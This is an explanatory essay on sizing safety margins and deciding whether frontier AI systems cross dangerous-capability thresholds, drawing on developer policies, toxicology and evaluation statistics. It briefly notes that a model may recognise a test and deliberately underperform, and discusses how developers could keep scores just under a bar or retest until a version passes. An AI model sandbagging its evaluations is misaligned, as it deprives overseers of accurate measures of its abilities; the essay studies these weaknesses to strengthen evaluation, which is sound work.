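Users make a model more capable after release by adding tools, writing better instructions and training it further. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such additions in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of them improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Anthropic's 2024 policy leaves a margin in case somebody fine-tunes or steals a model in the months after testing, though the company considers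 these effects very hard to estimate. If a developer publishes the weights, users can keep improving the model indefinitely and the developer can't withdraw it.

### A worked example in hours

These allowances are easy to combine on METR's time horizon, a scale that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Progress on this scale comes in doublings, so the developer divides the danger point by a factor for each allowance.

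Suppose horizons double every 4 months and the developer tests every 3 months. Between two tests, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7. Suppose also that attackers can get a horizon 1.5 times as long as the testers did, though this figure is a guess. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates measurement error. Its central value was 16 hours, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 55 hours, which is 3.4 times as long.

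| Allowance | Factor | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before the next test | 1.7 | 3 months |
| Ability the testers missed | 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| Measurement error | 3.4 | 7.1 months |
| All three multiplied | 8.7 | 12.5 months |

If the danger point is a horizon of 100 hours, the bar should be 11.5 hours, about a ninth of that. At the assumed pace, developers would take roughly a year to get from the bar to the danger point.

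More than half of that year comes from measurement error. If better tests halved this error, measured in doublings, its factor would fall from 3.4 to 1.9, and the whole margin would fall to a factor of 4.7, or about nine months. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would reduce the margin only to 6.1. A developer that wants a narrower margin should therefore probably add longer tasks to its tests before it tests more often.

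The table has no row for improvements by users. Such a row would matter most for a finished model that the developer releases and stops training. In that case, the first row drops out and an allowance of, say, 1.5 for users' tools replaces it, which makes the total 7.7 and the bar 13 hours.

### Multiplying the factors or combining them

By multiplying, the developer prepares for every error to be at its worst at the same time. Engineers who combine independent errors usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, because two large errors in the same direction are unlikely to coincide. On a scale of factors, the calculation uses logarithms:

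e<sup>√((ln 1.5)² + (ln (55/16))²)</sup> ≈ 3.7

Progress stays outside the root because the developer expects it to happen. Multiplying 3.7 by 1.7 gives about 6.2, and dividing the danger point of 100 hours by that puts the bar at 16.2 hours, ten and a half months of progress below the danger point. The choice of method can change whether a system crosses the bar. A system measured at 16 hours would be clearly over the bar of 11.5 hours but just under the bar of 16.2.

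Suppose each of the two uncertain factors has a 1 in 40 chance of being too small, as the upper end of a 95% interval does. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the combined margin is also too small 1 time in 40, while the multiplied margin is too small about 1 time in 150. A developer who accepts a 1 in 40 chance overall therefore doesn't need to multiply the factors.

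Those conditions don't quite hold here. The root assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, but testers rarely bring out more ability than a system has, so their errors in measuring it nearly always make the system look safer than it is. The developer should multiply by the typical gap and put only the uncertainty around that gap under the root. With a typical gap of 1.25 and a worst case of 1.5, the margin is 7.3.

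The two errors may also have a common cause. If a test contains too few long tasks, testers can't see what the system would do with more time or measure its horizon precisely. When errors always rise and fall together, combining them correctly gives the same result as multiplying them. So the bar should be between a sixth and a ninth of the danger point, and the weaker the tests, the closer it should be to a ninth.

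The developer also has to avoid allowing for measurement error twice. If it compares the upper end of a system's confidence interval with the bar, it has already allowed for that error and needs only the other two factors to set the bar, which puts it at 40 hours. Mythos Preview, with an upper end of 55 hours, would be over that bar too.

### Benchmark doses and uncertainty factors

Toxicologists have long set limits for substances whose danger rises gradually. In the benchmark-dose method, which Kenny Crump proposed in 1984, they give groups of animals different doses and fit a curve to the share that fall ill. They then choose a small but measurable response, often an extra risk of 10%, and use the curve to find the dose that produces it, called the benchmark dose. To allow for error in the study, they take the lower end of the benchmark dose's confidence interval.

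Toxicologists divide the lower end of the benchmark dose's interval by uncertainty factors, usually 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals tested and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the benchmark dose is 80 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the lower end of its interval is 50, the limit for people is 50 divided by 100, or 0.5.

An AI developer could do something similar with groups of people who attempt a simulated attack using systems of different capability. It might want to find the capability at which the success rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the limit in the hospital example, but it would need nearly 8,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Toxicologists have the same problem with small risks, so they measure a response of 10% and work downwards from there. The developer could find the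 capability that raises success in the simulation by ten percentage points, then divide it to get a lower threshold.

The older method started from the highest dose at which a study had found no significant effect. Small studies often miss real effects, so a company could get a higher limit by using fewer animals. With benchmark doses, fewer animals mean a wider confidence interval and a lower limit. A developer that releases its system whenever testing finds no clear sign of danger has the same incentive to test badly as companies had under the older method. If it based the bar on the lower end of its estimate of the danger point, better tests would allow a higher bar.

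Toxicologists generally multiply their factors, so two factors of 10 give 100, whereas the square-root rule would give 26. The US Environmental Protection Agency may apply up to five factors, whose product could reach 100,000, but a review it published in 2002 advised against going above 3,000. The reviewers evidently thought that full multiplication can become too cautious.

Dividing by a safety factor doesn't work on every scale of capability. Half a dose and half a time horizon are both definite amounts, but dividing 40 practice networks by nine gives a bar of about four, which nothing about the count of networks justifies. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary zero, so a developer would have to subtract points instead. Toxicologists can also check their factor of 10 against chemicals that have been studied in both animals and people, but nobody has comparable records of how much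 further attackers get than testers did. AI systems can also become more capable between evaluations, whereas a chemical's potency doesn't change between studies.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set the clearest numerical margin in a company's framework. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the capability that worried it. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model of the same ability would have needed without later improvements in training methods. Anthropic tracked it by the growth of capabilities, measured for example by prediction error on test data.

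The company chose a sixfold buffer because it planned to test after every fourfold increase. Suppose the danger point is at 600 units and the bar is at 100. A model at 99 narrowly passes, and training continues. By the next test it has reached 396, which is over the bar but still below 600. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while tests ran.

After the fourfold interval between tests, a factor of only 1.5 remains to cover both missed ability and measurement error. Anthropic also tested every three months. It later estimated that effective compute for leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 in three months, so the scheduled test would have come before the fourfold threshold and left a factor of 2.5. The full sixfold buffer equaled about six months of progress,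 half the margin in the worked example.

The definition of the threshold included part of the allowance for abilities that tests might miss. A model counted as dangerous if it could reach the listed abilities with extra training and tools that cost less than 1% of what its original training cost. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. The buffer had to be at least sixfold, but Anthropic could write new tests if the old ones turned out to leave a larger one. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

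Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer in October 2024. It said the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It also disclosed that it had never designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It saw little danger in this while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

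Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results would rise with further training and better elicitation. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In the worked example, that change alone would raise the progress factor from 1.7 to 2.8. The longer interval makes sense if the extra time improves the tests enough to shrink the other factors by more than this increase, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it does.

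### Margins without numbers

The EU requires a margin but lets the developer choose its size. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it divide each serious risk into tiers. These tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to the rule as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A signatory must therefore describe the next tier before its model reaches it.

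Under the Code, a company must apply a safety margin that suits the risk when it judges whether that risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, capabilities that testers failed to elicit, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that people get around the safeguards. The worked example doesn't include that last factor, but it moves the danger point. If safeguards stop eight attacks in ten instead of the expected nine, twice as many get through, and the harm reaches its limit at a lower level of capability.

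An auditor can use this list to check whether a company has forgotten an allowance, but it's harder to object that an allowance is too small. A company that wrote down 1.2 for progress, 1.1 for missed ability and 1.3 for measurement error would have addressed three of the items, but these multiply to a margin of only 1.7. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, in which margins depend on how uncertain the developer is. METR doesn't claim that following the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

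In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly recommend margins wide enough to allow for uncertainty in both estimating and reducing a risk. Like the drafters of the Code, they leave the size of the margin to be settled case by case.

Developers whose models are well behind the leading ones can use inexpensive public benchmarks to keep a safety margin. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for these developers, has them set each bar significantly below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. If a model reaches any of these bars, the developer must start full testing for dangerous abilities. The template leaves the bars blank but lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory procedures, human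 experts scored 79% and GPT-4o 57%.

In 2024, the AI company Magic promised full tests once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. METR's template lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of that year's leading models, so Magic's bar was at about the level of systems already in public use.

Bars like these rest on the observation that models of that ability have been available for some time without causing a catastrophe, so they don't require an estimate of the danger point. That observation is weaker evidence of safety for a model with unusual training, which could be average at general questions but dangerous in one field, so METR excludes models specially trained on biological or chemical data. The approach also doesn't help the leading developers, who have no stronger model to stay below.

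### Warning lines and precursor abilities

A developer can divide the margin with two thresholds. It starts to prepare at the lower one and stops at the upper one until the safeguards are in place. METR's template for smaller developers has them publish both once their models approach the frontier. The lower threshold is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability. The upper threshold is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. Outsiders can then see how wide the margin is and whether it shrinks from year to year.

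Google DeepMind has used a warning line. Its first framework, in May 2024, called for early-warning tests that would leave a buffer before a model reached a critical capability level. In 2025, its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model hadn't reached the critical level for cyberattacks but had passed the alert threshold. The company thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards.

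Anthropic also had a lower, yellow line and an upper, red line, but the distance between them wasn't obvious to readers. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* had to guess that the yellow line was meant to be at least six times lower than the red line in effective compute.

Evaluators can also get early warning by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that a system would need before it could have the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this for automated AI research. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher. Under METR's template, testers look for tasks that the dangerous ability requires and that a model still can't do after a serious effort to make it succeed.

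Suppose the danger point is a horizon of 100 hours. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, a system at the danger point would complete about 93% of eight-hour tasks. A system that completes only 40% of them has a horizon of about 5 hours, far below the danger point, and testers can establish this without running any 100-hour tasks. But once a system completes nearly all the eight-hour tasks, testers can learn little from them about how far it is from the danger point.

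Precursor tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Failing results could have ruled out danger, but the passing results left Anthropic in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either high or low.

A precursor test can also mislead if the harm doesn't require the easier ability. A system might be poor at writing attack code from scratch and still break into networks by adapting code it finds online. Developers therefore need precursors for each likely route to the harm. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, proposed sorting a series of precursor abilities into zones by how close each is to a red line. Companies would tell government AI institutes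 as soon as internal tests revealed a precursor ability.

### What a wide margin costs

A bar at a ninth of the danger point triggers about a year early. If the safeguards are ready, honest users face a year of refusals and identity checks that the danger doesn't yet justify. If they aren't, the developer has to hold the system back.

People may also stop taking the alarm seriously. Sendelbach and Funk reported in *Alarm Fatigue* (2013) that between 72% and 99% of alarms from hospital monitors are false, and that nurses who hear alarms all day respond more slowly or switch them off. An AI company has far fewer alarms, but each one is more expensive to respond to, and its staff will remember the last false one.

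A warning that a model may be dangerous can remain unresolved for months. Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's scaling policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that more than nine months of work, including a well-resourced randomized trial, had still not produced compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

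Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. He expects a long period in which companies can't show that a risk is low and no one can yet show that it is high. If a company paused alone during that period, he thinks most people would see it as "crying wolf".

His argument is weaker against a wide margin for less burdensome measures. Anthropic could put filters on its own model without persuading anyone else, and Karnofsky credits the policy with making those filters more robust. A developer can reasonably start monitoring well before the danger point and stop training closer to it, provided it has time to build the stronger safeguards in between.

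### Developers who stop just below the bar

A developer that knows the bar can aim to finish just below it, but the calculation of the margin assumes that developers don't aim for a particular level. Economists call a rule a notch if crossing a line by a tiny amount causes a sudden jump in cost. People and firms typically respond by bunching, which means that unusually many stop just short of the line and unusually few end up just beyond it.

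Suppose each additional practice network a system can break into reflects general skill worth $1 million a year in sales, and the safeguards required at scores of 50 and above cost $8 million a year. A system that scores 56 then brings in $48 million after the cost of safeguards, while one that scores 49 brings in $49 million without them. A developer that could build a system that scores 50 to 56 therefore earns more by stopping at 49, and crossing the bar is more profitable only above 57.

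Many French labour rules apply from 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that their number drops sharply from 50 on. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, found large, sharp bunching below the points where Pakistan's income tax jumped. But most taxpayers just above those points didn't respond, even though they would have kept more money by earning slightly less. They may not have known the rule or been able to adjust their income. A large AI company knows its own bar and chooses when to stop training, so it should find it easier than most taxpayers to stay just below the threshold.

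Bunching below the bar uses up part of the safety margin when a developer lowers only the system's score, but leaves the margin intact and reduces the danger when the developer makes the system worse at hacking. A system that would break into 55% of all such networks has about a 13% chance of scoring 49 or less on a random set of 100. If the developer tests five slightly different versions on fresh sets and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about half. A margin sized for one honest test is therefore too small if the developer can keep testing versions until one passes.

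There is little evidence that AI developers behave this way, but Anthropic has acknowledged the incentive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky wrote that the company's risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressure". Both accounts accompanied an explanation of why Anthropic was loosening its commitments, so they served the company's case, but they are also admissions that its judgement of its own models was under pressure.

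It is unclear from actual scores whether AI developers keep their models just under thresholds. The biological uplifts of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were both just under Anthropic's threshold of 2, which looks like bunching but could also happen if models were steadily improving towards the threshold. When Claude Opus 4 scored below a different threshold in an earlier trial, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. OpenAI likewise placed Astra in its highest class, although this made the model more expensive to release. Only a handful of AI models come near any given threshold in a year, far fewer than the very large numbers of cases in the studies of French firms and Pakistani taxpayers.

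A developer or regulator can reduce the incentive to stop just below a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if a model fell just below one, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. METR's template goes further and has an outside reviewer approve each increase in scale in advance, based on evidence that the next model won't reach a danger point without safeguards.

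Keeping the bar secret, or choosing new tests each time, would also make it harder to aim for a score just below the bar. Anthropic no longer specifies its tests in advance, so its policy has no fixed score to stay under. But without a published score, outsiders can't count how many models score just below the bar.

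## Deciding which side of the bar a system is on

A system is over the bar if it would score above it with unlimited testing. A developer has to judge this from a limited number of test runs, which can make a safe system look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. The developer therefore needs a rule for results that either kind of system could produce.

### What ten trials can establish

AISI has typically given a model ten attempts at its 32-step network. A model that completes the attack twice has a measured success rate of 20%, but its true rate over thousands of attempts could be quite different. Anterola and colleagues give an exact 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56% for this result. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the lowest and highest true rates at which the result would not be very surprising. If the true rate were just under 3%, a model would complete two or more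 of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. There would be the same 2.5% chance of two or fewer successes if the true rate were about 56%.

The same method gives an interval of 7% to 65% for three completions in ten attempts and 26% to 88% for six. These intervals overlap, so a model with six completions may be no better than one with three. If two models both succeed 45% of the time, their results in ten attempts each will differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. More attempts narrow the interval slowly, and 20 completions in 100 still give 13% to 29%.

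Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts 5% of the time, so a developer that sees no successes can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 26%. The table shows how easily a short test misses a real ability.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in ten attempts | Attempts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
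|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |

A low success rate matters more if attackers can keep trying. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In one test, each model had 30 attempts at breaking into the simulated network of a small online shop, and none succeeded without being given part of the solution. Thirty failures are still compatible with a true success rate of 9.5% per attempt. OpenAI's main measure for this test was success within 12 attempts, which a model with that rate would achieve about 70% of the time.

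Published intervals can also be too narrow. OpenAI calculates its own with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples from the attempts a model has already made. The company warns that this method captures the chance variation in a model's results on a fixed set of problems, but not all the variation that comes from the choice of problems. It also warns that the intervals can be too narrow when there are few attempts and the model fails or succeeds on nearly all of them. For example, if a model fails all ten of its attempts, every sample drawn from them also consists of ten failures, so the interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%.

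The number of different problems can matter more than the number of attempts. If a system breaks into 50 of 100 different networks, the exact interval is 40% to 60%. If the developer instead makes ten attempts on each of ten networks, and the system always gets into five of them and never into the others, it still succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts. But the developer has tested only ten networks, so the interval for networks of that kind is 19% to 81%. If a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse on it, extra trials don't remove the resulting error.

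### Lower and upper bounds

Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once the lower end of the interval for full completions is above zero. They chose the lower end so that the verdict wouldn't depend on "a single noisy draw", but one completion is enough to trigger the rule, however many attempts were made. The lower end is 0.25% after one completion in ten attempts and 0.0025% after one in a thousand.

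That makes false alarms unlikely, because a system that can't complete the attack won't do so by luck, though it might exploit a flaw in the test. The danger is missing a capable system. A system that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and the developer would need 59 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Anterola and colleagues want the number of attempts fixed in advance, which stops a company from ending the test early, but a company that wants to avoid the safeguards could still commit to a small number. Cost is a poor excuse for doing so, since 59 runs would cost around $5,000 at the roughly $85 per run that AISI paid.

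A lower-bound rule is even weaker when the bar is above zero. With a bar of 5% and ten attempts, a system needs three completions before the lower end of its interval is above the bar. A system with a true rate of 20%, four times the bar, would complete fewer than three about 68% of the time.

The developer can instead require safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below the bar, so that it has to show the system is safe. Ten attempts could never clear a system under a 5% bar, because the interval would extend up to 26% even if the system failed every attempt. The table gives three tests that can clear a system. In each, a system with a true rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

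| Attempts | Completions allowed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The shortest test wrongly holds back nearly half of the systems whose true rate is a fifth of the bar, while the longest holds back 4% of them. Developers therefore benefit from testing more under the upper-bound rule, whereas under the lower-bound rule they benefit from testing less.

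### How sure a developer needs to be

The two rules give opposite answers when there is little evidence, and a developer can choose between them by comparing the losses from the two mistakes. The loss from a false alarm is the burden that unnecessary safeguards place on the developer and its honest users. The loss from a miss is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden they would have imposed.

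Let p be the probability that the system is over the bar. Going without safeguards has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The safeguards are the better choice when the first is larger, which happens when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a false alarm costs $8 million and a miss costs $400 million, the developer should apply safeguards once the probability p that the system is over the bar exceeds 8/408, or about 2%. At a probability of 3%, the expected cost is $12 million without safeguards and $7.8 million with them, so the developer should apply them even though the system is 97% likely to be under the bar.

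| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Probability at which to act |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 19 times as much | 5% |
| 50 times as much | 2% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |

If the test is the only evidence, an upper-bound rule at 95% confidence roughly amounts to acting once p exceeds 5%. That suits a developer for whom a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A lower-bound rule at the same confidence amounts to waiting until p exceeds 95%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Scientists often demand this standard of proof before announcing a discovery, but it is a strange one for deciding whether to put a filter on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

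A developer usually has other evidence as well, such as the results of earlier models. Suppose that before testing it sees a 30% chance that a system can complete some attack 20% of the time, and a 70% chance that it can't complete the attack at all. After ten failures, the first possibility has a probability of

0.3 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> / (0.3 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> + 0.7) = 4.4%

With a trigger of 2%, the developer still has to apply the safeguards, because the probability would fall below 2% only after 14 failures in a row.

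This rule treats every miss as equally bad, although a system slightly over the bar may still be well short of the danger point. A more exact version compares the cost of the safeguards with the harm they are expected to prevent. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of harm a year, an 8% chance of causing $20 million and a 2% chance of causing $400 million. Its expected harm is 0.9 + 1.6 + 8 = $10.5 million a year, most of it from the least likely case. Safeguards that prevent 90% of that harm would save about $9.5 million a year, so they are worth having if they cost $8 million a year.

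No formula can determine how bad a miss or a false alarm is, and a company may weigh them differently from the public because it bears most of the loss from a false alarm but little of the harm from a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm for society but the company bears only a tenth of that harm, the company's own interest is to act when the probability that the system is over the bar reaches about 17%, instead of 2%. Publishing the probability at which it acts would at least show which of the two thresholds the company was using.

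### A laboratory trial of uplift

For biological weapons, testers have to measure how much a system helps people, which takes far more work than counting how often it finishes an attack. The most thorough public attempt is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

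The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The study mainly measured whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

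Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people a lot or helped them substantially. On these figures, reliably detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. Because the researchers had not chosen this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. But people with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.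 They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them. In assembling DNA, the AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true uplift has about a 13% chance of being 2 or more. With Anthropic's bar of 2, which it set for written protocols, a lower-bound rule would not require extra safeguards, but an upper-bound rule would. Under the rule that weighs the two kinds of error, the developer should apply them if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

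The trial is weaker evidence about today's systems because it used models from mid-2025. A determined attacker might also work for longer than eight weeks and have more skill than these participants, most of whom were undergraduates. Still, the trial's results differed sharply from the models' test scores. The models were chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

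### Three systems that companies couldn't rule out

Companies have mostly put the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe, at least in their most prominent decisions. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said its policy required them if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic hadn't decided whether Opus 4 needed the protections and said it might remove them if further study showed they were unnecessary.

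Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests, where a poor result shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and rule-in tests, where a good result shows that it has one. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants, but its evidence on Opus 4 came from both kinds.

In the trial of written plans for a biological weapon, the model's uplift was 2.53, below the lower bar of 2.8. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic reported both average scores with a margin of ± 13 points. Even if the ± 13 is the spread between individuals, the reading that gives the narrowest interval, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so Anthropic was right to conclude that the result was too close to rule out the danger. On the other hand, every participant made critical mistakes in their plan.

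Anthropic also divided scores on two long virology tasks into three zones. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and a score in between would call for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

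The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger protections on its next frontier model, whether or not it had shown they were necessary, because it wanted them working before they were needed. This preparation made a false alarm less harmful, since the filters already existed and blocked only a narrow range of requests. When a false alarm would do less harm, weaker evidence is enough to justify acting.

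Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been on the cusp of High, and OpenAI reasoned that improvements that each look minor can together carry a model over a threshold, in effect rejecting the sorites argument that no single small step can matter.

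Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that the company couldn't be sure the model was dangerous, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His reasoning follows the cost-based rule but doesn't use numbers. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5, also without definitive evidence.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. It scored higher than the other models on a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols but did worse than the median expert. Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard biology questions. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. However, the exact 95% confidence interval for four out of ten is 12% to 74%, and SecureBio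 had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference.

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on similar doubts about Astra's cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* quotes the company on "strong enough performance" in preliminary evaluations but reports no scores. OpenAI said it had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The consequences were heavier than for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI paused all work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached Critical, so the alarm was justified by its own standard.

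None of the three decisions came with a probability. No test can prove that a risk is zero, so "cannot rule out" could apply to any model. In practice it means that the remaining doubt is larger than the company accepts. Anthropic, for instance, was confident that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection, ASL-4, but gave no probability for that judgement or for its "cannot rule out" judgement. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether a company applied the same standard to both judgements or will apply it to its next model.

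### One verdict from many tests

ChatGPT agent went through seven kinds of biological evaluation, and its developer had to combine the results into a single yes or no. One option is to act if the system crosses the bar on any test. With ten independent tests that each give a false alarm 5% of the time, a safe system would then set off at least one alarm 40% of the time. Another option is to act only if the system crosses the bar on all ten, but if each test detects a dangerous system 80% of the time, all ten would detect it only 11% of the time.

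A developer can also weigh each test result by how much it should change the estimated probability that a system is dangerous. If that probability starts at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose the system passes three tests, each of which dangerous systems are four times as likely to pass as safe ones. If the tests are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 to 19, and the probability rises to 77%. But if the three tests measure the same skill in slightly different words, they provide little more evidence than one. The odds are then about 4 to 19, and the probability is about 17%.

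Tests of biological knowledge overlap a great deal. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They regard a low score on such tests as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because the tests leave out practical skill and access to a laboratory. More tests of the same kind would therefore do little to show whether a high-scoring model is over the bar.

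Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons wasn't strong, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 because the evidence left the danger plausible. These conclusions are compatible if a developer should act even when the chance of danger is well below 50%.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a simpler way to reach a verdict. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more risk in chemistry and biology than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This saves Anthropic from repeating every argument, but it relies on the earlier verdict being right. Differences too small for the tests to detect can also add up over a long chain of such comparisons.

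### Judgement and the missing number

Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that he couldn't tell what result would have changed the decision. By his account of Anthropic's findings, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No participant's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the estimate rose by the same proportion again, to 27 days, a reader still wouldn't know whether that crossed the threshold.

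Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's verdict on cyberattacks, though he admitted he didn't know how to find the right answer either. He said the company's marginal decisions were ultimately based on "vibes", but thought most of them were good. He worries that a series of modest improvements will one day include a real change in what people can do, and that this method won't catch it in advance.

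There is a good case for leaving room for judgement. ChatGPT agent's virology score was no higher than those of earlier models, but SecureBio's experts noticed that it was better at finding obscure publications and could handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation. A rule based on the virology score would have missed both improvements. Experts can also recognise when a high score means little, for example because the model found the answers online.

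Judgement can also make up for a badly worded threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons, as CB-2 was then worded. Anthropic considered this reading too literal and decided that Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the threshold. It may well have been right, since a chatbot that summarises papers also helps a weapons team in some sense. But a company that can decide what its threshold means after the test can also decide that a dangerous model hasn't crossed it.

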